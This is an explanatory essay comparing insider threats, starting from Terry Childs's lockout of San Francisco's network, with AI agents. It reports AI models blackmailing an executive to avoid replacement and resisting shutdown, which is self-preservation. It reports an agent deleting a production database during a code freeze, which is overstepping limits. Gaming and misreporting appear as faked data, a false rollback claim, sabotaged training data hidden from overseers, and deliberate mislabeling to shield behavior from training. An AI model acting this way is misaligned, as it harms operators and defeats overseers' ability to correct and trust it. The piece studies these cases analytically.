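In December 2007 a power failure wiped the configurations of a device at one city agency, because Childs had kept them in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. He said he had done this so that nobody with physical access to the device could extract them. The agency's security officer objected. Childs suggested disabling the password recovery feature instead, and the officer and Tong agreed. Childs then disabled the feature on such devices throughout the city. It couldn't be turned off on the network's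 five core devices, so he erased their permanently stored configurations. After a power cut, those devices would stay offline until he reloaded the configurations. Tong had told him not to store configurations this way, and did not know that he had done it everywhere.

In February 2008 Childs refused a direct instruction to give Ybanez access, and then refused to give Tong the passwords. In June he ranted at a new security manager who had come to inventory the equipment, photographed her with his phone, and told Tong, "This means war." Managers began to worry about violence and decided to move him to other work.

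They told him so on July 9 in a room at the Hall of Justice. A personnel officer was present, and Tong, other staff and engineers from the equipment maker Cisco listened by speakerphone. Childs first told Richard Robinson, the department's chief operating officer, that he no longer had access. He then gave passwords he knew were wrong, and said that no backup configurations existed, although he had a copy in his backpack. A police inspector joined the meeting and warned him that refusing could be a crime, but he still didn't hand over the network. Police arrested him on July 12. On July 21, in jail, he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

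### Two explanations

Childs testified that he was protecting the network. He thought his managers were careless about security and that nobody else in the department was competent to run it. Other witnesses supported parts of this. Three experts said it was unwise to give out an administrator's password over a speakerphone, and a defense expert said managers generally don't need such access. ABC7 News reported that at sentencing, his lawyer Valerio Romano said Childs had "put the security of the network above his own well-being" by going to jail.

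Prosecutors argued that Childs wanted to make himself impossible to replace. The department had warned staff of layoffs, and he had long opposed giving any of the work to outside firms. The city was also about to connect its law enforcement systems to the network, which required a criminal background check, and he had old felony convictions he had concealed when he applied for the job. The most awkward fact for his defense was a copyright application in which he claimed the network's design as his own intellectual property. He had sent a lightly edited version of the design to the Library of Congress, where anybody could inspect it. He testified that he hadn't known it would be public.

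The prosecution also argued that Childs gave no security reasons for his decisions when he made them. According to the judgment, though, he did give one to the agency's security officer in December 2007. That doesn't explain why he didn't mention security on July 9, when he told Robinson only that management was not qualified to have the passwords.

### What the jury had to decide

The jury did not have to choose between these explanations. To convict Childs, it had to find that he knew he was disrupting or denying computer services to an authorized user, that he had no permission, and that he was acting outside the scope of his job, meaning that his conduct was not reasonably necessary to his work. None of this requires a wish to do harm. California's 1985 law had banned the "malicious" disruption of a computer system, but the version that replaced it in 1987 requires only that the person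 act knowingly.

Jason Chilton, a juror and network engineer, said the hardest question was who counted as an authorized user, because the city had no written policy. In IT World Canada's *Interview with Terry Childs juror*, he explains that an email settled it. In late June, Childs had created accounts on certain devices at Tong's request and emailed back the user names and passwords, copying Robinson. About a week later he refused to give Robinson the passwords, saying Robinson wasn't qualified. The email is strong evidence against that explanation, though it covered only some of the equipment, and Childs might have been more worried by a request for control of everything.

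One juror wrote to the judge that he felt pressured to agree with the other eleven, who wanted to convict Childs. The judge removed the juror for disclosing the deliberations and for suggesting that he might not be impartial if he didn't get the lunch break he wanted. An alternate replaced him, and the jury convicted Childs the same afternoon, in April 2010.

The jury also found that the loss exceeded $200,000, which lengthened the sentence. This finding did require intent, because the law applies to someone who intentionally takes, damages or destroys property. But the California Court of Appeal read "taking" broadly enough to include a temporary loss of control. The finding therefore establishes that Childs meant to keep the city out, which he had more or less admitted, but reveals little about his reasons. The prosecutor, Conrad Del Rosario, was asked about those reasons after the verdict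 and told ABC7 News, "I can't say what was in his mind."

In August 2010 Judge Teri Jackson sentenced Childs to four years in prison, two for the offense and two for the size of the loss. She said he had built a system "that he felt he owned". In May 2011 a court ordered him to pay the city $1,485,791. According to Courthouse News, he left prison that year, having served much of the sentence before his conviction. He argued on appeal that the law was meant for outside hackers and that his dispute with the city was an employment matter. The appeals court rejected this in October 2013 because the offense does not require unauthorized access.

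### Why the usual categories fit him badly

If the prosecutors were right, Childs was a malicious insider, because he used the network to protect his job at the city's expense. His own account is harder to classify. It would make him negligent under the three questions used earlier to sort insiders, because he knew what his superiors had ordered, meant no harm and acted for himself. But he deliberately locked his managers out, while the negligent Veterans Affairs analyst did not want a burglar to have his hard drive.

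The official definitions also disagree about Childs. He is a malicious insider under CERT's 2012 definition, which does not require intent to do damage. CISA defines intentional threats as involving personal benefit or a grievance, and Childs denied both. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes him among its human examples and notes that insider risk as commonly defined covers people who believe their actions are "righteous or harmless", which makes him an insider threat but doesn't settle which kind.

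Childs may have been loyal to the network but not to the city that owned it. An engineer who won't sign off on a bridge she thinks unsafe may be doing her job, but she doesn't stop her employer from asking another engineer. Childs could have objected in writing or resigned, and Chilton thought he could have avoided prison by creating an account for someone else and letting the city remove his own. By withholding the passwords, Childs made a decision that belonged to the city. An AI model that resists being shut down raises a similar problem, since it may be trying to finish the task it was given.

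Motives can also be mixed. A person can honestly believe that his colleagues are incompetent and also enjoy being the only one who can do the job, and he may not know which motive is stronger.

### Inferring intent from conduct

Investigators can't observe a motive, so they infer it from what a person knew, hid, prepared, stood to gain and did when challenged. There was evidence of all five against Childs, and he had an explanation for most of it.

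Knowledge of the rule is usually the easiest to establish, because orders and policies leave records. Tong had told Childs to share access, and the police inspector had warned him about the law. But practice can differ from official rules. Tong had tolerated Childs's sole control for most of a year and returned the envelope unopened, which could reasonably have suggested to him that the arrangement was acceptable. That excuse was much weaker by July 9, because Childs had refused several explicit requests.

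Concealment shows that a person expected someone to object. After the meeting, staff found active network devices inside two padlocked filing cabinets in Childs's laboratory, with cables running through holes cut in the sides. He had also connected modems that let him into the network without leaving a record. He had an ordinary reason to want remote access: a fire that March had knocked out two core devices, and the city had earlier refused to buy equipment he had asked for. Administrators routinely hide things from intruders, so hiding something from an employer is more informative. But even Childs's lies to Robinson don't settle his intent, because he would have lied whether he was guarding his job or thought Robinson would wreck the network.

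The evidence of preparation looks worst in hindsight. On July 8 Childs disabled the ports through which an engineer could have recovered the passwords. On the morning of July 9 he changed the password and set the core devices to accept an administrator from only one computer. He testified that he made this last change because he would be working at the Hall of Justice and wanted access from there. Chilton thought Childs had expected trouble, because Tong had emailed Childs the week before about coming organizational changes. But administrators change settings all the time, and the last changes before a dispute will look like preparation for it. Unlike Davis Lu's lockout program at Eaton, which had no legitimate use, most of Childs's settings had some security purpose, even if competent engineers would have rejected them.

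Benefiting from an act is, by itself, weak evidence of a selfish motive. Childs told a coworker that the city couldn't "screw with" him because he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later called a joke about his skill. Anyone who is hard to replace gains some job security, even if they became so through hard work. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake by taking a bad outcome as proof of a selfless motive. Childs lost his job and his freedom, but Chilton believed Childs had expected the city to give up and call him back.

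People who are confronted often behave in ways that look guilty. The jury heard that Childs did not respond to the inspector's warning, and the judge allowed jurors to treat this as an admission if they thought an innocent man would naturally have denied the accusation. But a person may say nothing for fear of making things worse, and lawyers commonly advise silence. After the meeting, Childs drove to Nevada and withdrew almost $10,000 in cash. Chilton suspected that this turned an employment dispute into a criminal case. But Childs needed money for a lawyer, and he returned home, where police arrested him.

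Five signs are also weaker evidence together than they seem if one trait can produce them all. Jurors described Childs as paranoid. A paranoid engineer with no wish to hurt anyone would hide equipment, restrict access, distrust his managers and react badly to an unexpected meeting with the police. Investigators learn more from evidence that only one explanation easily accounts for, and the June email is the best example in this case.

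### Why most people a screen flags are innocent

The rarity of saboteurs, which weakens CERT's behavioral signs, affects any attempt to find them before they do damage. A hypothetical example shows how much. Suppose that 5 of a company's 10,000 employees are saboteurs, and that the company has a screening method that flags 90 percent of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else. On average, the results would be:

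| Hypothetical company | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Other employees | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |
| All employees | 104.45 | 9,895.55 | 10,000 |

The screen flags about 104 people, of whom about 4 percent (4.5 of 104.45) are saboteurs and 96 percent are innocent. A manager who hears that the screen is "90 percent accurate" may assume that a flagged employee is probably guilty, but the 90 percent is the share of saboteurs who get flagged, not the share of flagged people who are saboteurs.

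The screen is still useful. Being flagged raises the chance that an employee is a saboteur from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 23, which justifies a closer look but not dismissal. If the company fired everyone on the list, it would lose about 100 innocent people to remove four or five saboteurs. For half of the flagged people to be saboteurs, the company would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 2,000 innocent employees, which would be very hard for any method based on behavior.

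A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the company applies another method, with the same error rates, to the 104 people. It would flag about four saboteurs and one innocent employee, so roughly 80 percent of those flagged would be guilty. But if the first method looks for secretive behavior and the second is an interview that secretive people tend to fail, the same innocent people will fail both, and the guilty share will be much closer to 4 percent than to 80.

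The first response to a flag should therefore be a step that does little harm to an innocent person, such as confirming that a colleague also has the passwords or testing the backups. More serious measures need evidence specific to the person, such as a program like Lu's, which can justify suspending someone at once.

San Francisco's managers already knew, without any screening, that one man controlled the network. Tong judged the risk by Childs's character. He reasoned that Childs would never harm FiberWAN because doing so would reflect badly on Childs's own work. He was arguably right, since the network never went down, but the city was still locked out.

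### What a wrong classification costs

When an employer treats a loyal or careless employee as malicious, the employee may lose their job, reputation or freedom. The employer loses that person's skills, and colleagues learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes. The accusation may also deepen a grievance, as sanctions can in CERT's model. Childs's lawyers called the July 9 meeting an "ambush". Nobody can know whether Childs would have cooperated with one trusted colleague in private, but his refusals in February make it doubtful.

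Childs had to repay $1.49 million, of which $379,861 covered the city's attempts to regain control between July 9 and July 21. The remaining $1.1 million covered work done after he handed over the passwords, including a new security system and a search for signs that he had been reading other departments' data. There was no evidence that he had broken in, but the California Court of Appeal held that the city was entitled to protect itself without waiting for him to do so. The city could have skipped much of the later work if it had been certain that he was only stubborn.

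The opposite mistake gives a malicious insider time. After Tong decided not to confront him in 2007, Childs disabled the recovery features, erased the stored configurations and installed the modems. Each step made a later confrontation riskier for the city. By July 2008 the city had more than 65 departments on the network and had to postpone maintenance on a building's power supply for fear of wiping the configurations. If Childs had wanted to destroy the network, he would have had more than a year to prepare.

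These mistakes harm different people, which affects which one managers make. An executive who fires a suspect rarely suffers for being wrong about him, whereas a confrontation would have immediately caused Tong to miss deadlines. Chilton blamed the managers as well as Childs, and told ABC7 News that they "did everything wrong that they possibly could". Tong could have avoided both mistakes in the spring of 2007 by requiring a tested backup and a second administrator, a rule that Eaton also lacked.

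## Anthropic's test of AI models as malicious insiders

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation many times and change one detail. They can't do this with a human case, for example to learn whether Terry Childs would have given up the passwords on July 9, 2008, if his managers had asked differently. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran this kind of test in a June 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*. Its researchers gave language models access to a fictional company's email and let them discover that the company was about to replace them. Many of the models then blackmailed the executive responsible. Policy researchers have since cited the study to argue that insider-risk programs should cover AI models.

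### The fictional company

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had first tried the idea on a single model, Claude Opus 4, then its newest. It put the model in a fictional company whose internal emails disclosed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, which contains a deployer's standing instructions to a model, Anthropic told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to Anthropic's account, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Claude attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Claude's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

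For the June study, Anthropic tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Nolan, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, 2025). Each model had a harmless business goal, such as serving American interests, and could read and send email. In the blackmail scenario, the company's new leaders had different priorities from those in the model's instructions. An executive named Kyle planned to wipe the model with his superiors' approval, and a colleague had failed to talk him out of it. The emails also revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

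The study had two other main scenarios. In one, about corporate espionage, models leaked sensitive defense blueprints, according to VentureBeat. In the other, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the model could cancel an emergency alert that a company executive's life depended on. Most of the models were willing to let the executive die when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

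### Blackmail rates in 2025

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | Adapted |
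| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | Adapted |

The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the adapted tests come from a Particle.news summary, *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*, and the other rates come from Nolan. VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 percent for leading developers' models, so at least one model whose rate the press seldom quoted scored well below DeepSeek-R1. The three lowest rates come from altered versions of the scenario, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

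The control conditions are the best evidence about what caused the behavior. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the models acted ethically when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. Either one could be enough to produce harmful behavior. Researchers could not make this kind of comparison with CERT's case files.

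The researchers also added plain prohibitions, such as "do not blackmail", to the system prompt, which made the harmful behavior less common but did not end it. Keeping Kyle's private messages out of the model's reach would probably have protected a deployer better, because the model could not have threatened to expose an affair it had no information about.

### How closely the models resembled a malicious insider

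A blackmailing model looks a lot like a malicious insider by the three questions used for the human cases. It had authorized access to the email, no outsider was directing it, and it seemed to know that blackmail was wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of the reasoning that models wrote out before acting. Models that chose blackmail often acknowledged that using the affair as leverage might count as blackmail, then argued that their goal justified it.

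Some models also took steps to conceal what they were doing. Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* describes a run in which Claude gave Kyle a seven-minute deadline and settled on wording that hinted at the affair without an explicit threat, noting that this kept "plausible deniability". Investigators who found a note like that on an employee's computer would treat it as strong evidence of intent.

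The model had no grievance, however. The threat of replacement resembles a triggering event in CERT's account of sabotage, but the model had no history with the company beyond what the emails contained. It could go from reading about the wipe to threatening Kyle in a single session, so a manager would have no earlier lateness or arguments to notice as warning signs.

The model had no money or career to protect. Its written reasoning described blackmail as a way to keep working toward its assigned goal, since "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because a model that cared only about the goal should have welcomed a more capable successor with the same values, yet Claude Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs with such a successor. It may have had some tendency to preserve itself, or it may have been imitating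 the way AI systems behave in fiction. The blackmail rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The biggest difference is that the model had fewer options. Davis Lu could have complained about the reorganization at Eaton or found another job. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". A court would be more lenient with an employee in that position than with one who had several honest ways out, though few courts would accept losing a job as an excuse for blackmail.

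*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) instead compares a misaligned agent to an employee who has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organization's goals, and who seems loyal and passes audits until an unfamiliar situation exposes the difference. This fits the goal conflict in the blackmail scenario fairly well, because the model was still pursuing a purpose that the company's new leaders had abandoned. An employee who stays loyal to the previous management's strategy can do serious damage without seeking personal gain.

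The survey also claims that no test before release can detect such an agent, because by definition it behaves correctly under evaluation. That is true only of the agents its definition covers. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a test, so either that model was a different kind of insider or the definition is too narrow to cover the misaligned agents that developers can catch.

### Objections to staged scenarios

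A few weeks after the study appeared, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticized the wider field of research on whether AI models scheme against people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

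Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers may be doing something similar when they write an elaborate story and then report the model's response as scheming. They mainly object that the scenario in the blackmail study steered the model towards the unethical act. They point out that Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They think the result shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

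They also suspect that some alarming results show only that a model behaves inconsistently when its instructions conflict. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then says another is better. If the model sometimes recommended the second, nobody would consider that a threat to humanity, although many studies of scheming have the same structure.

Some of these criticisms apply less to the June study than to the headlines about it. The researchers measured rates across 16 models and included a control, so they did not rely on a single anecdote. The control shows that the threat and the goal conflict mattered, but the objection about contrived settings remains, because the experimenters had closed off the alternatives in every scenario that included a threat.

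The prohibition experiment is harder for the critics to explain. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a fully compliant model that can scheme is much less worrying than one inclined to scheme, because people can tell it what to do. In the blackmail study, researchers told the models not to blackmail, and some did it anyway. A critic could reply that the system prompt also gave the models a goal, and that they followed the stronger of the two instructions. But a deployer who writes both expects the prohibition to take precedence.

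Researchers also disagree about how to describe the models' behavior. The Anthropic researchers wrote that the models "didn't stumble into misaligned behavior accidentally; they calculated it as the optimal path". Summerfield and colleagues object to such language because a model has no single identity and can take on many roles. They compare it to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about what he believes or how he behaves offstage.

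DLA Piper makes a similar argument. It describes the blackmail as a predictable result of a model playing the "rogue AI" familiar from science fiction, and mentions a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because the story contains one. (Chekhov advised playwrights to leave out any gun that nobody would fire.)

The actor comparison helps predict behavior. If models blackmail because the emails read like a thriller, they should do it much less often in an ordinary office, where nobody arranges for a compromising secret and a threat of deletion to arrive together. The comparison matters less for the harm. An actor knows what is part of the play, but an agent with a working email account may send the same message to a real person, who would have to deal with the threat whatever role the agent was playing.

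Anthropic's researchers had conceded part of the criticism in advance, writing that real deployments offer more nuanced alternatives, which make a model more likely to raise its concerns or find another way. They also said they had seen no evidence of such behavior outside experiments. They defended the narrow choice as a way to "funnel all misalignment into a single category of behavior", which made the models easier to compare. The design is reasonable for finding out whether a behavior exists and what triggers it, but it cannot show how common the behavior is. That also depends on how often a deployed model meets such a situation, which the researchers did not measure.

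### Why newer Claude models pass the test

The 2025 rates are out of date, at least for Anthropic's models. Kutasov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0 percent on the test. Anthropic's shorter version of the post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports the same score for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, compared with up to 96 percent for Opus 4. These are Anthropic's scores for its own models, so they don't show how current models from OpenAI, Google or others would do.

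Kutasov and colleagues explain the original behavior much as the critics do. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. They think the blackmail test presented a situation this training did not cover, so the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how AI characters behave. One piece of evidence is that, in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

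The researchers then compared several remedies on a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22 percent of runs. That rate is an average over the blackmail scenario and two others, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

- Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent.
- Training on similar scenarios in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent.
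- Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the text.

The third result is the most encouraging, because the training conversations were very unlike the test. A model that has only learned to pass a particular test may fail a different one. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on blackmail, but in situations unlike its training scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can hide a problem without removing much of it.

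In another experiment, researchers gave a model documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude and fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories seem to reduce the behavior, which fiction about treacherous machines may have helped cause, but the researchers say they don't fully understand which features of the stories matter.

They also caution that a score of 0 percent covers only the situations they tested, and that most of their experiments used small and mid-sized models. Models released later may also have been trained on text about the blackmail test, which the press covered widely. The experimental models had not been, because Anthropic finished their original training before it published the study.

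A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed the internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing an evaluation. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 percent. This was still far below the 2025 rates, so most of the improvement remained, but this model's perfect score had depended partly on something like an employee's awareness of being watched.

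### Sabotage and false labels in 2026

Lynch, the lead researcher on the 2025 study, and his colleagues spent the summer of 2026 looking for new failures in 14 more recent models. They again used simulated workplaces, but gave the models more freedom than in the blackmail test. They tried to distinguish a model that makes an ordinary mistake from one that understands it is in conflict with its operator and goes ahead through an unauthorized route. Security staff distinguish accidental from malicious insiders in the same way.

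In the clearest case of sabotage, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a research agent at a fictional AI laboratory. The team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and Gemini had objected that this would take away the model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead restricted Gemini's posting rights and told it the decision was final. Gemini then replaced the procedure's data with zeros, so the run finished normally but changed nothing. It reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions before release.

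Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Most other models also interfered in some runs, but they told the team, except in one run by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. The models that interfered resemble Childs more than Lu, since they overrode the people in charge for reasons they presented as principled. Unlike Childs, the ones that disclosed their interference left their managers able to respond. Gemini mentioned that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, but it hid its interference at about the same rate in the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't easily explain the sabotage.

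In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to overstate a safety result. It reported this to the team lead and then to senior management, and at first accepted their decision to publish. After the release, when the evidence disappeared from a shared drive, it tried to email outside auditors. The system blocked the message, so it gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a public question. A working internal channel delayed the breach but did not prevent it. Models rarely leaked information directly. Opus 4.7 did so in three of 20 runs, and each of the others did so in one or none.

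These rates call for caution because the researchers deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. A low score may only mean that they did not find a version in which that model would fail. With 20 runs per model, they consider the results sufficient to show that a behavior recurs, but not to rank the models.

Their labeling experiment comes closer to the controlled research that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Models read 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and judged whether the AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, the judging model read that developers would use transcripts labeled "non-compliant" to train future models against such behavior. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4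 percent. When the transcripts to be used this way were instead those labeled "compliant", the rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 percent.

The transcripts stayed the same and only the stated use of the label changed, so conflicting instructions or a sensational scenario can't easily explain the difference. Several models also wrote that they were giving the wrong label to protect behavior they considered right. Models from OpenAI, Google and others gave the wrong label far less often, but this comparison is less reliable because every transcript showed a Claude model refusing, on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

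Insider programs often give employees a legitimate way to object, so that an honest employee doesn't have to choose between obeying and breaking a rule. The blackmail test gave the models no such option. In the labeling experiment, Lynch and colleagues added one by letting the judging model decline to give a label. Most Claude models then declined in most cases, and Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 4.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 percent of calls.

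## AI agents that harm their operator without a hostile goal

In July 2025, a month after Anthropic published its blackmail study, an AI coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses. The user had told it repeatedly to change nothing. Nobody had staged the situation, and no outsider was directing the agent. SaaStr's founder published many of the agent's replies, so the incident can be examined as an investigator would examine an employee's conduct, by asking whether the agent had been given the rule, whether it misread the situation, and whether it hid what it had done.

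### The deleted database

Replit is a service for building software by describing it in ordinary language, which its users call "vibe coding". Its agent writes the code, tests it and puts the finished program online. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, spent more than 100 hours with it that month and posted about it on X. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he was delighted at first. He ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

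On July 18 he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent ran database commands anyway and erased the production database, which held SaaStr's live records. The agent counted records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

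The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. It claimed that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not work on databases and that no earlier version had survived. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses.

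Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X on July 20 that the agent had deleted data from the production database. In the post, which NDTV reproduces, he called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Most of the other details come from Lemkin and from the agent's replies to him.

### Rule, misreading, concealment

The agent had the rule. Lemkin's instructions forbade further changes without explicit permission, and the agent cited them when he confronted it. In SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the company counts eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. (The Register quotes Lemkin's "eleven times" remark after a complaint about invented records, so he may have had another instruction in mind.)

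It is less certain that the agent could still read the rule when it ran the commands. An AI model works from a limited amount of text at a time, and during a long session the software around it may shorten or drop earlier instructions. Replit also had no setting that enforced a freeze, so SaaStr's freeze existed only as instructions in a chat, which the agent had to weigh against everything else it had read.

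The agent may have deleted the data because it mistook the live database for an empty test copy. It later said that it saw a database query return nothing, "panicked" and ran commands without permission. At the time, Replit projects used one database both for development, where deleting test data is routine, and for live service. SaaStr admits that it hadn't realized this. If the agent made this mistake, it broke the freeze knowingly but didn't mean to destroy live records. The log of its commands, and any reasoning it wrote before running them, would be much better evidence of what it believed than its later explanations.

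An employee's confession is useful because he may remember what he was thinking, whereas an AI agent's explanation need not rest on any such memory. In his question to the agent, Lemkin had already accused it of deleting the whole database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed with all of it. It called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part" and, when he asked it to rate the severity, gave itself 95 out of 100. People who have made a terrible mistake often write that they panicked, so a model trained on human writing can easily produce the same explanation whether or not it is true. The agent was also wrong about the rollback around the same time, which is a reason to doubt its account of its motives.

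Although SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion, the agent admitted it when Lemkin asked, and its false claim about the rollback made the damage look worse than it was. A saboteur might make that claim to prevent a recovery, but ignorance is a simpler explanation, because SaaStr also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

The invented records are better evidence of concealment. Lemkin described a database of 4,000 fictional people and said the agent had lied about the result of a unit test, a check on one small part of a program. An employee who did this would be hiding his failures. An agent may do it without aiming to deceive the customer, because its training rewarded software that appeared to work, but the customer gets the same false report. Lemkin later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim about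 the data instead of relying on it (*AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025).

The negligent insider is the closest human category. The agent broke a rule, apparently to get on with its task. Most of the remote employees who knowingly broke rules in Posey and Shoss's study did so for the same reason. The usual remedies for negligence work less well on the agent because they depend on the employee learning from the experience. On July 20, two days after Lemkin reported the deletion, he posted that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent broke another one within seconds.

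As Masad's main remedy, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and to confine the agent to the development side by default. This protection did not depend on the agent's behavior. Replit also gave the agent its documentation, improved the restore feature and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

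### The agent that lost its instruction

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a related failure on X in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email and told it to suggest messages to delete but wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room. By her account, it lost the instruction in the process and began deleting her email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to rush to the computer it was running on.

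If Yue's explanation is right, this agent was closer to an accidental insider than Replit's was, because it had received the rule but no longer had it when it acted. The Northern Ireland police employee similarly forgot a worksheet after an interruption. Yue called it her own rookie mistake. Weeks of success with the test inbox had persuaded her to give the agent more access, an effect CERT's researchers call the trust trap. It would have been safer to let the agent read the mailbox but block it from deleting anything until she approved, because condensing the conversation cannot remove a restriction enforced outside it.

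Failures without a hostile goal seem to be more common than hostile ones. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Google DeepMind monitored about a million coding-agent tasks and attributed most of the events it flagged to misinterpretation or overeagerness rather than adversarial intent.

### The shutdown tests

When an employee disobeys an order, a manager can repeat it more clearly to find out whether he misunderstood it. San Francisco's managers in effect did this with Terry Childs, who kept refusing after a police inspector warned him that he might be committing a crime. Researchers can repeat an order to an AI model a thousand times in slightly different words, and two groups did this after some models interfered with their own shutdown.

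In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported an experiment in which it gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, sometimes even when told in advance to allow a shutdown. Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control* concludes that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are harder to interrupt as a result.

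Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, suspected that the instructions were unclear. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes the team's version of the test, run mainly on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect problems by running a command repeatedly, then submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next one would trigger a shutdown before it could submit anything. The researchers varied what they told the model and ran each variation 1,000 times.

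| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one and the old one will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

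The 7 percent figure exaggerates the resistance, because Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure. It treated a model that first tried to save its answers the same as one that disabled the shutdown script. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' rates aren't comparable.

The most direct evidence about the motive comes from two versions in which the model complied. In one, shutdown no longer stopped it from finishing the task, and in the other, the researchers told it that it would be wiped. A model that valued its own survival would have had a reason to resist in both. Given the clarified instructions, with or without the warning about replacement, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied every time over 500 runs.

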